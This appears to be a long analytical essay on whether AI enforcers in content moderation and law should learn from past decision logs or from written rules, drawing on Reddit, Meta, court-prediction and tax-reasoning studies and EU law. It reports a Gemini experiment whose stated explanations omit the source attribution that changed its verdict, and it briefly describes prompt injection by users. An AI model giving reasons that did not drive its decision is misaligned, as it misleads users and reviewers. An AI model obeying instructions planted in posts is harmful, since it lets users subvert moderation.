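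Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether the moderators' mistakes are random or consistent. A model can't easily predict random mistakes, so they lower its score much as they lower the rule-follower's. But if moderators always let regular members insult one another, a model can learn that habit and score higher by repeating it. The test therefore favors log-trained models most when moderators share a habit of departing from the rules, whether that habit is an unwritten norm or a bias. Reddit moderators also often overrule one another, so even a fellow moderator would score well below perfect.

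The same problem affects Jev's gains from precedents. A precedent can raise the score by showing what a vague rule means or by showing how moderators depart from it. The results on Facebook's policy help to separate these effects, because the annotators only decided which part of the policy a sentence violated and had no chance to be lenient in enforcing it. Precedents helped most there, which suggests that much of their value lies in explaining the policy. Some of the gain may still come from learning how the annotators divided 41 overlapping categories.

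Real logs can contain errors on the scale of the example. Social Media Today reports that Meta puts its "enforcement precision" at 90 percent, which would mean about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure, that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Both figures can be true because most posts never break a rule, so removals are a small share of all content.

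Changes in how reviewers work can also change the labels that models are tested against. Meta estimates how common violations are by having reviewers label samples of posts. In late 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent. The company attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, not to users' behavior. A model tested against labels from before and after that change could get different scores even if its decisions stayed the same.

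A better test would ask people who know the rules, but have not seen the moderators' decisions, whether each answer follows from the text. It would accept more than one answer where the text allows it, and "not enough information" where the text requires more information than the case provides. RuleSafe-VL comes close, because its labels record what experts think the policy implies for each case. However, experts did not review every label. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude to make provisional judgments and sent every disagreement to experts. Where the models agreed, the experts audited only a random sample of 300 cases, so the unaudited labels could still contain mistakes that both models made.

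A legal realist would object that this test favors the other side because it counts every tacit norm as an error, even those that moderators could defend in public. Scoring a system against both the log and the experts would at least show where the two differ, so that someone could examine those cases.

### Reddit moves to written rules

Reddit is now building its own enforcement around the written rules. It announced Rules Hub in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). The tool uses language models to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule. Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually replace the enforcement functions of Automod, Reddit's moderation bot. Moderators will have less need to maintain lists of forbidden words, which led one bot to delete "entrenched".

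Reddit moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it removes a post or sends it to them for review, according to a Reddit announcement quoted by Social Media Today. They can also test a rule on older posts before turning it on and inspect logs of why the system acted, Android Authority reports.

The trial on older posts brings past decisions back into a rule-guided system. If Rules Hub would remove something that moderators had allowed, the moderators have to decide whether the rule is badly worded or they were too lenient, and they could learn a good deal from that. But if they always reword the rule until the system agrees with their past decisions, they will write their old habits into the rule, much as ICE adjusted its risk tool to match its officers' decisions.

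Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities and first made it generally available to new ones, which have few or no past decisions to learn from. Reddit says the system is not ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. These are also the communities where Jev gained most from precedents, and where moderators have the most to lose if a model applies the written rules without information on how they enforce them.

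### Meta replaces reviewers

Meta planned for language models to handle more than 90 percent of review requests for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark model. Switching models can change what the company removes even if the rules stay the same.

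Meta claims that its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the change was "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's account of their complaints, the systems have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Some teams have lost a third or half of their staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

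Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 posts are routine and 100 are difficult, and reviewers get 10 percent of each kind wrong, making 100 mistakes. An AI system that gets 8 percent of the routine posts and 15 percent of the difficult ones wrong makes 72 + 15 = 87 mistakes, or 13 percent fewer. But it is 50 percent more likely than the reviewers to get a difficult post wrong. Meta could settle the matter by publishing error rates for each language and type of content, and by saying who decided what counted as an error.

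Some of Meta's other figures depend less on its reviewers' opinions. The company reports that AI reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80 percent, although users might also report less for other reasons, such as losing faith that anyone will respond. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, calls the use of more advanced AI promising but asks for more openness about test results and for independent oversight.

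Appeals could provide an independent check if people decided them, as Meta says they do for disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. The models have also been trained partly on human decisions on appeals. If AI takes over more of the appeals, later models will increasingly learn from the decisions of earlier ones, and fewer people will be able to notice mistakes the models share.

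## Legal informatics: predicting courts and applying statutes

Courts publish judgments that set out the facts, the arguments and the reasons for the decision, whereas Reddit moderators often remove a comment without explanation. Researchers in legal informatics, the study of computing applied to law, have used this material to test both views of how a machine should decide. Some train models on past judgments to predict how a court will rule, which is what Holmes thought lawyers do. Others give a computer the text of a statute and have it work out how the statute applies to a particular person.

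### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on 584 of its cases on degrading treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of them. The researchers removed the passage that announces the outcome and recorded how often common words and short phrases appeared in the rest. The best classifier predicted the outcome correctly in about 79 percent of the cases it had not seen.

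The court's account of the facts predicted the outcome better than any other section. The section on legal arguments did worst, with 62 percent accuracy. Aletras and colleagues cautiously took this as support for legal realism, because the judges seemed to respond more to facts than to legal reasons. But 360 of the 584 cases had no section on legal arguments, which would itself lower that section's score. The cases are also unusual, since in 2015 the court turned away about 83,700 applications and gave only 891 judgments on the merits. If clear law settles most complaints early, the judges will seem less bound by law in the few that remain.

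### Facts written after the decision

A more serious problem is that the court wrote those accounts of the facts itself, as part of the judgment. Suppose a prisoner complains of overcrowding and claims to have had 2 square meters of space, while the government says it was 4. The judgment will give whichever figure the judges believed. A model trained on judgments can learn that "2 square meters" goes with a violation. It will then score well on other judgments, but only because their text already contains the judges' decision on the disputed fact. It can't help a lawyer with a pending case, who has both figures and doesn't know which one the judges will accept.

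Aletras and colleagues, who had no access to the original applications, acknowledged that the court might word the facts to suit its decision. They thought the effect was limited because the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, measured the effect by comparing models trained on two texts about the same cases. For some cases, the court publishes a summary of the complaint, with questions for the government, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained models on these summaries, and the same kinds of models on the facts in the final judgments. They tested each model on the year after its training data. The table shows the accuracy of H-BERT, a language model adapted to long documents.

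| Year of decision | Always answering "violation" | Facts from the judgment | Summary published beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 84% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 65% |
| 2020 | 67% | 56% | 62% |

In 2018 and 2019, the model lost most of its advantage over a constant answer when it used the earlier text. In 2020, it did worse than a constant answer with either text, and the researchers could not explain why.

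Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because the early summary gives only the applicant's side and so lacks information that the judges later had. The summaries' shorter length does not seem to be the reason. When Medvedeva and colleagues cut the facts in the judgments to about the length of the summaries, a simpler model did about as well as before.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used information available before the judgment. Those 12 reported accuracies between 56 and 79 percent, while many of the others reported more than 90 percent.

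Early documents are hard to obtain, so some researchers instead try to remove signs of the outcome from the judgments. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims by workers in British employment tribunals. Their models read short summaries of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the result. Phrases such as "claimant failed to" still revealed the result. The researchers used a language model to pick out 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome. The scores below are macro-F1, in percent, for predicting whether a claim won, lost or ended some other way.

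| What the predictor used | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
| Everything except the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries | about 51 |

The model could get most of its score from giveaways, but it did almost as well without them. That is encouraging, but the list of giveaways is doubtful. A law professor who checked a sample of the phrases agreed with the language model on only 53 percent of them. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to name a common complaint about wages, which everyone would know before the hearing. The other 4,800 phrases may also contain hints that nobody spotted. The score of 61.6 therefore doesn't show how well a model could forecast a case that is still open.

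Enforcement logs can leak the decision in the same way. An officer who has decided to fine a driver may write "driving aggressively" in the notes, while one who has decided on a warning may write nothing. A model trained on those notes will match the officers closely in tests but do worse on the road, where it has to decide before anyone has written the notes.

### Working out Alice's tax

Researchers who work from statutes can avoid this problem, because the correct answer follows from the law and the facts, whatever any official decided. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) presents a test called SARA, based on nine simplified sections of the US tax code. It has 376 short invented cases. In 276 of them the question is whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes.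 The researchers also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program, and the resulting program gets every answer right.

Here is a question of that kind, made up from the test's provisions. Alice married Bob on January 24, 1993, and a court decree legally separated them in 2016. She has no children or other dependents, and her taxable income in 2017 was $40,000. How much tax does she owe for that year? In the test's notation, the marriage becomes four facts, with `m1` as its label:

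```
marriage_(m1).
agent_(m1, alice).
agent_(m1, bob).
start_(m1, "1993-01-24").
```

More facts record the decree and the income, and the program then looks for an amount that satisfies `tax(alice, 2017, Amount)`. Section 7703 treats a person who is legally separated under a decree as unmarried, so Alice counts as unmarried although she never divorced. The rates for unmarried people therefore apply. For an income between $22,100 and $53,500, the tax is $3,315 plus 28 percent of the amount above $22,100:

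3,315 + 0.28 × (40,000 − 22,100) = $8,327.

The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is noticing that a rule about marriage in one section changes the tax rate in another.

The language models of 2020 could not do this. They scored between 47 and 55 percent on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well when the researchers deleted the statute. Holzenberger and colleagues point out that a statute states a rule once, whereas models like these learned from patterns repeated across many texts. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 questions about amounts because GPT-3 handled such large numbers poorly.

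Progress since then has been fast. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested several models on those 100 questions in three ways. In the first, the model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax. In the second, the model translated both into Prolog, and a logic solver (a program that derives what follows from the coded rules and facts) calculated the tax. In the third, the solver already had hand-coded statutes, so the model translated only the facts of the case, and it could consult the five most similar cases with their correct translations. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar.

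| Right / wrong / no answer, out of 100 | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Model translates statutes and facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Hand-coded statutes, similar solved cases | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

These OpenAI models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so a current model working alone would probably beat 76. The solver also has an advantage however strong the model is, because an auditor can follow the exact steps that led to the solver's answer, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

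The solved cases work somewhat like precedents, because they show how to express a situation in the terms of the code. On Reddit, some of Jev's gains from precedents might have come from copying the moderators' departures from the rules, but that can't happen here because no official chose the answers. However, the hand-coded statutes and the solved cases were tested together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

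Accuracy doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the errors would cost if the provider had to pay for them. Overstating someone's tax costs the full excess, understating it substantially costs a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall, and refusing to answer costs $270, the average American's expense for filing. In the third setup, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5, so an agency choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it, even though it cost an average of $248 per case compared with $16 for GPT-5. Excluding the cost of refusals, GPT-4.1's eight errors cost about $23,400 in total and GPT-5's nine cost about $230.

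SARA is also easier than real law because its creators edited the statutes to remove ambiguity. Many legal rules depend on whether someone acted "reasonably", which no solver can calculate. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 language models and a group of people to make 25 such judgments, and the models' answers generally tracked the people's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) adds that people disagree with one another much more than models do. A model could therefore give more consistent answers about vague words, but asking several models would provide little protection against a mistake they share. Some judges and scholars hope that such answers can make rulings more objective, but someone still has to choose the model and word the question, and Pruss and Allen reject the hope as a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

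### A war crimes appeal for judges and GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, the closest direct comparison of machine and judge, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same materials to US federal judges. They wrote four versions of the file, varying whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. The defendant's personal qualities had no bearing on the legal question.

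| | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Large |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Law students in the same experiment had responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran also tried prompting the model to behave more like a human judge, but this did not work.

The result for the judges is less certain than it looks. With 31 judges, each comparison sets about 15 against 16. If about half of each group would uphold the conviction, the difference between the groups has a standard error of

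√(0.25/15 + 0.25/16) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. Precedent could have moved the judges by 20 or 30 points without the experiment detecting it. The large effect of sympathy is harder to dismiss. On the other side, many answers from GPT-4o are still the answers of one model, not of many independent judges.

The experiment also complicates the choice between rules and past decisions, because judges' behavior can conflict with the published decisions they are supposed to follow. GPT-4o followed precedents, which are themselves past decisions. A model trained on what these 31 judges did would have learned to favor the sympathetic defendant and give precedent little weight.

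GPT-4o behaved like a formalist, a judge who decides by rules and precedents alone. A Washington Post column, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, asks whether the human judges' behavior shows their fallibility or their superior wisdom. A formalist would reply that two defendants who did the same thing should not get different results because one has a more appealing life story. The opposing view is that a judge's sympathy can be a sign that a rule is about to produce an injustice, the kind Fuller warned about with the truck in the park. The students did not show this sympathy, so perhaps judges acquire it with experience. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran recommend that AI support human judges rather than try to replicate them.

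Whether formalism is a merit depends largely on what the judge has to decide. This appeal was about a point of law, so the defendant's charm was irrelevant and formalism looks like a merit. A sentencing judge often should consider personal circumstances, so ignoring them could be a defect. An AI enforcer might reasonably be a formalist about whether a driver broke the speed limit but not about how large the fine should be.

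Language models are not formalists in general, either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examined the halo effect, in which a person's prestige improves how others judge them, and the virtuous victim effect, in which people think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. Compared with people, the models showed a smaller halo effect and a larger virtuous victim effect. Their answers also varied between runs, and some models occasionally refused to answer. An agency that wants a system unmoved by sympathy would have to test the system on the kind of cases the agency handles.

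Language models look better in a study of sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that each model's proposed sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, while accepting that nobody knows the correct sentence. But a model can pass this test easily without choosing the right sentence. If half the judges choose two years and half choose six, the average is four and every judge is two years away from it. A model that always answers five years is only one year away, even if the right sentence is two. The result is good evidence that the models are less noisy than judges, but it can't reveal a bias that the judges share.

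### Warning judges who depart from similar cases

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes training a language model on case law to check whether a judge's decision fits the trend of earlier cases. The judge would still decide the case, but could reconsider a draft that departs from the trend or explain the difference.

Suppose a judge makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, while a model gets 200 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model warns the judge whenever they disagree, it will give 260 warnings, 180 where the judge is right and 80 where the judge is wrong, so 69 percent of the warnings will be mistaken. A judge who followed every warning would make 200 mistakes instead of 100. Carefully reconsidering each flagged decision could catch up to 80 of the judge's 100 mistakes, so the warnings are useful only if judges feel free to ignore most of them.

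That freedom may not last if superiors count the warnings. Medvedeva and McBride oppose allowing or requiring judges to check their decisions against predictions, because judges should be independent and base their decisions on law. They also fear that law could stagnate, since a model can learn only from past decisions. If a court had always given too little weight to one group's testimony, the system would warn the first judge who gave it proper weight, but not the judges who kept undervaluing it. Superiors who relied on the warnings would discipline officials for departing from their colleagues' practice, whether or not those colleagues were right.

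### Reasons, appeals and both sides of the story

Courts' decisions are still better material for a machine to learn from than most enforcement logs, partly because judges give reasons, which rule out many of the rules that would otherwise fit their decisions. But reasons can mislead. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's personal qualities seem to have influenced the judges, who did not mention them in their reasons. Written reasons are therefore a good guide to what a judge was prepared to defend in public, though they may not show what influenced the decision. Knowing what the judge would defend is more useful for telling a tacit norm from a bias.

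Appeals correct some of the labels. When a higher court overturns a decision, a model's builders can remove or relabel it, whereas a mistaken speeding ticket usually stays in the log because the driver pays. But an unchallenged judgment isn't necessarily right, and Medvedeva and McBride point out that many cases that could be appealed never are.

Courts also hear both sides, and the human rights cases suggest how much that matters. When Medvedeva and colleagues tested a simple model on cases from 2019, using summaries of the applicants' complaints, its F1 score was 0.73 for violations but only 0.57 for non-violations. With the facts from the final judgments, which include the state's side, the scores were 0.79 and 0.80. Hearing arguments also carries a risk, because the more skillful advocate may win with the weaker case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*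 (2026) tests this by having 20 model setups judge arguments from advocate models of differing ability.

An enforcement log usually contains only the officer's account. A driver who was rushing someone to a hospital may have told the officer so, but unless the officer wrote it down, a model trained on the log will treat the case as ordinary speeding.

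## Changing the standard and giving reasons

The driver on the way to the hospital could contest the ticket only after finding out which standard the system had applied. Finding out is harder if the standard has recently changed, or if nobody can state what it was.

### Meta rewrites its hate speech policy

On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its policy on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct". According to the change log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the company deleted bans on comparing women to household objects, calling transgender people "it" and saying one hates a group. As with the gaming forum's deleted exception, a model given the written policy could apply the new version at once, while one trained on Meta's earlier removals would keep enforcing the old one.

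Only some of those removals became wrong labels. Tier 1 of the policy covers the most severe attacks, such as comparing people to insects, and protects immigrants and refugees as well as groups defined by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. Tier 2 covers insults and calls for exclusion, and does not protect people merely for being immigrants. Meta used to treat comparing people to filth as a Tier 1 attack but now treats it as a Tier 2 insult, so users may call immigrants filthy but may not say the same of Hispanic people.

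The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) reproduces examples that Meta marked "Allow" or "Remove" to train its staff. The old policy prohibited every claim in this table:

| Earlier removal is still a correct label | Earlier removal is now a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Hispanic people are dirty | Immigrants are filthy |
| Black people are all drug dealers | Immigrants are all thieves |
| Lesbians are stupid | Transgender people are mentally ill |
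| White people are more intelligent than Black people | Mexicans are lazier than Asians |

The two claims in each row are similar, so a classifier trained on the old removals is unlikely to distinguish them. Because the revision mostly permitted more speech, most posts that reviewers left up are still labeled correctly. The outdated model would err mainly by removing posts that are now allowed.

A model trained on past decisions adapts slowly to a new policy. Suppose the log contains 10,000 removals of posts that the policy now allows, and reviewers add 100 decisions a day to leave similar posts up. After *t* days, the model's estimated probability of removal is 10,000/(10,000 + 100*t*), so it takes 100 days to fall to one half. It could take much longer in practice, because a post that nobody reports or reviews adds no decision to the log. Meta could have people relabel the old posts under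 the new policy, but the labels would then come from the written policy rather than past practice.

A model that has the new text can also get the answer wrong. The public policy only summarizes the more detailed rules that Meta's moderators enforce, which the company usually keeps secret, according to The Independent. The public version prohibits allegations of "basic criminality" against ethnic groups. That seems to cover both the claim about drug dealers and a claim that all Japanese people belong to the yakuza, a criminal organization. But Meta's training examples allow the second claim. After The Intercept published the examples, Meta said it had marked one "Allow" by mistake. A model trained on them would have copied the error.

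Reddit's communities also revise their rules often. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied archived rules from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. For each type of rule, they summed the changes in the number of rules between consecutive snapshots and divided by the total number of rules of that type in all snapshots. The result was 0.70 for rules about off-topic or low-effort posts, 0.82 for rules about hate speech and 1.08 for rules about enforcement itself. The archive has only four or five snapshots per community on average, so these are not monthly rates. But a log that covers several years probably mixes decisions made under different rules, especially different rules about enforcement.

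### When practice changes but the text does not

The log of past decisions is sometimes more up to date than the written rules. New America, a think tank, describes white supremacists using company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. Moderators who learn the code can remove such posts under an existing ban on slurs, and their recent decisions will record the new usage. A language model given only the ban may fail to recognize the coded slurs. In *Bending the Rules* (2026), a legal study of Facebook's moderation, Keydar, Mor and colleagues are more hopeful that language models can infer coded meanings from context. That should work better for a long post with many clues than for a three-word comment.

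A company can also enforce a rule less without changing its wording. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports and less on automated searches for milder violations. *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, warned that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas. Enforcement against hateful conduct on Facebook did not stop. Keydar and colleagues cite Meta's figure that from April to June 2025, the company itself found 87.5 percent of the hateful conduct it acted on there. But this share would be the same if Meta had found 875 of 1,000 violations or 175 of 200, so it can't show whether enforcement fell. One could find that out from a decision log but not from the Community Standards.

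The log is a good guide to changing practice only if the builders discard old decisions fast enough. Suppose the removal rate for a certain kind of post rises by *d* each month, and the log gains *m* decisions on such posts each month. A model trained on the last *w* months underestimates the current rate by about *dw*/2, and chance adds an error with variance σ²/(*mw*), where σ² is the variance of a single decision. The expected squared error is

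(*dw*/2)² + σ²/(*mw*),

and it is smallest when *w*³ = 2σ²/(*md*²). If the rate is near 50 percent and rises by 2 percentage points a month, and the log gains 100 decisions a month, the best window is about 2.3 months. A model trained on two years of decisions would be 24 points too low. But a short window contains few examples of rare violations, and the builders do not know in advance how fast practice will change.

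They also have to find out why the standard changed. Moderators who start removing a new slur have adapted the rule to new conditions, whereas King County's food inspectors became more lenient because the county began publishing ratings. A model trained on recent decisions will follow both changes.

### A clause or a resemblance

When a rule-guided model removes a post, the platform can tell the user which clause the post violated. With a log-trained model, the platform can say only that moderators usually removed similar posts, unless it picks a clause to cite afterwards.

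If a decision cites a clause, the user has something specific to dispute. Someone accused of using a slur can reply that the post quoted the slur to condemn it, which Meta's policy allows. If the decision cites a resemblance to past cases, the user can complain of unequal treatment, for example that moderators left up an almost identical post last week. That can be a good complaint, and lawyers often argue this way from precedent. But judges explain which similarities matter, and users can't learn that from a classifier's score. Software can retrieve the most similar posts from the log, but the classifier may have reacted to something else, such as the user's dialect.

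The clause can be misleading too. A language model's explanation, unlike a logic program's steps, may not be what produced its decision.

In an experiment that illustrates the problem, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and a claim that Jewish people own nearly every major American television channel. Gemini classified it as hate speech. When the researchers added "According to NYT", Gemini classified the claim as not hate speech, with the explanation that it did not express hatred or incite violence. When they attributed the claim to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Gemini again classified it as hate speech.

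Only the attribution changed, but none of the three explanations mentioned it. The reason Gemini gave for allowing the second version applied equally well to the others. There can be good reasons to treat a news report differently from a personal claim, but a user would need to know that the source had mattered. The paper gives one answer for each version from one model, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is.

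A platform can measure how much a model's decisions depend on the clause it cites by changing the policy and running the same posts again. Suppose a model cites the clause on insults for 100 removals, and the platform deletes that clause from the prompt. If the model still removes 70 of the posts, it didn't need the clause for those 70 decisions. Either another clause also covered those posts, or the model was relying on something outside the policy. Builders can test a model trained on logs of past decisions in a similar way by changing the features of a case, but they have no clause to compare the results with.

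### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. As Keydar and colleagues explain, it requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict content and to submit those reasons to a public database. Platforms must also have an internal complaints system and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. If a platform removes a post for breaking its own terms, Article 17 requires the platform to identify the term, explain why the post breaks it, and disclose any use of automated means in the decision. Article 20 prohibits platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means.

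These duties are easier to meet with a rule-guided model, because a post's resemblance to earlier removals does not show which term it violated. But a platform could use a log-trained model to make the decision and other software to pick a plausible term to cite. The user would then receive a reason that had played no part in the decision. The same can happen with a language model. Keydar and colleagues conclude that the Act does not yet solve the mismatch between policies and automated enforcement.

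*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes many systems for welfare, policing and migration but not ordinary content moderation. An agency using a model trained on officials' past decisions could probably explain the model's role, for example that a high score sent a benefit claim to staff for review. It is less clear whether being selected for an investigation is a serious enough effect for the right to apply.

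It is also unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Article 86 is due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. For the systems that Article 86 covers, these obligations now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final text from the Council of the EU doesn't change the wording of Article 86, but it does postpone the provisions of the AI Act that define which systems are high-risk. Agencies could therefore argue that nobody can rely on the right to an explanation until December 2027.

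### Rules by the millions

Legal scholars often distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 mph is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because an official has to decide later what is unreasonable. Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's policy has become more like a rule while its enforcement has become more like a standard.

The policy's growth supports the first half of the argument. Facebook's section on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024, as the company added definitions, examples and exceptions. The company published its internal enforcement guidelines in April 2018, and the January 2025 revision cut the section to about 1,300 words.

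Enforcement changed in the other direction. Early systems looked for forbidden words, so moderators could point to the exact rule behind each removal. Classifiers trained on posts labelled by people were more flexible but still depended on those labels. A language model also applies patterns learned from vast amounts of text. Keydar and colleagues compare each pattern to a tiny rule and call the result "rules by the millions". The model applies these patterns mechanically, but there are so many, with such varied weights, that its decisions look like case-by-case judgment. Nobody can read the rules or predict which will matter. As a result, decisions depend more on the model and less on the people who write the policy, while outside bodies such as the Oversight Board still look mainly at the policy's wording.

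The evidence for the second half of the argument is weaker. The Gemini experiment used a one-sentence definition of hate speech, which is itself a standard, so the model unsurprisingly behaved as if it were applying one. Meta's real policy explicitly prohibits claims that Jewish people control media institutions, but has an exception for people who report or condemn someone else's speech. A model with the full policy might have treated all three versions alike, or cited the exception. Models trained to follow detailed policies, such as CoPE, show that better instructions and training can reduce this looseness but not remove it.

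Although Facebook's policy is long, it also leaves Meta some discretion. When a user's reason for repeating a slur is unclear, Meta may remove the post but does not have to. Human moderators do not apply long policies exactly either, as Willner found at Facebook.

The argument applies at least as much to a neural network trained on logs of past removals. Such a network also combines a huge number of learned patterns that nobody can read, and the moderators it copies may have followed a loose standard.

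### Deliberation and appeals

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to policy as prompt on wider grounds. They argue that moderation is a way for a community to govern itself. Volunteer moderators discuss difficult cases, users appeal, and people's understanding of the rules changes in the process. If a model applies the rules instead, the volunteers get less practice judging cases and may become worse at revising the rules. They may also start rewording the rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that users can't get around it.

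Some of their technical objections apply only to language models that follow instructions. The model's developer usually adds instructions that take priority over the platform's. If those instructions treat a word as unacceptable, the model may not follow the policy of a community that permits it. Users can also try to mislead the model by putting instructions in a post, which is known as prompt injection. An ordinary classifier does not follow instructions, so it avoids both problems, although users can still fool it with misspellings.

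The objection about deliberation applies to both approaches. A log-trained model learns from the results of past discussions but doesn't hold new ones. Neumann and colleagues warn that AI "can only look backward". This is true of a language model's knowledge of how people use words, but less true of a prompt that a community has just rewritten. Their paper is a short argument without an experiment of its own, so it doesn't show how much expertise moderators would lose. It is a more convincing case against removing people than against written rules, and they accept that AI could assist human decisions.

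The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reaches a similar position. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), York and McSherry accept that platforms will keep using automation, which can spare human moderators from viewing disturbing material. EFF wants automated systems to help moderators, not replace them. It calls on companies to disclose when they use automation, check it regularly for bias, assess its effects on human rights and hold outside vendors to the same principles. It also says users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and people should decide those appeals promptly. EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices in order to favor particular speech.

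These demands apply whether a model learns from rules or from decisions. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. Those systems predate policy as prompt, so replacing written policies with past decisions would not avoid such failures. EFF also cites a 2025 report that found errors in labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few speakers as annotators and partly because the languages had changed.

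Appeals work differently under the two approaches. A reviewer can check a rule-guided model's decision against the policy. Checking a log-trained model's decision against the log of past decisions would often just confirm the pattern the user is complaining about, so the reviewer would have to rely on the written rules or personal judgment.

Appeals can also correct the log, but only for people who use them. If 100 removals are mistakes and 20 of those users appeal successfully, 80 wrong labels remain. Those 80 will not be a random sample of the mistakes if some groups find it harder to appeal. EFF says researchers report that ways to reverse wrongful removals have almost disappeared in the Arabic-speaking world.

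## Ways of combining rules and past decisions

A reviewer who hears an appeal can check the decision against the rule and compare it with earlier cases. At least six designs for AI enforcers also use both sources. They differ mainly in what happens when the rule and the past decisions conflict.

### Showing the model rules and precedents together

The most direct design gives a language model the rule's text and a few similar past cases. Mazzoni and Failla tried this on Reddit comments, and their stronger model became more accurate when they added precedents to the full list of rules. But such a prompt doesn't specify how much weight the model should give a precedent.

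Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, borrow a stricter procedure from the courts:

1. Software retrieves the past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new case.
2. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent, or as a case that doesn't apply because it differs in some important way.
3. The new case gets the decision that the chosen precedents support.

Suppose the software retrieves 15 comments and a volunteer marks six of them as precedents. If moderators removed five of those six, the new comment is removed too.

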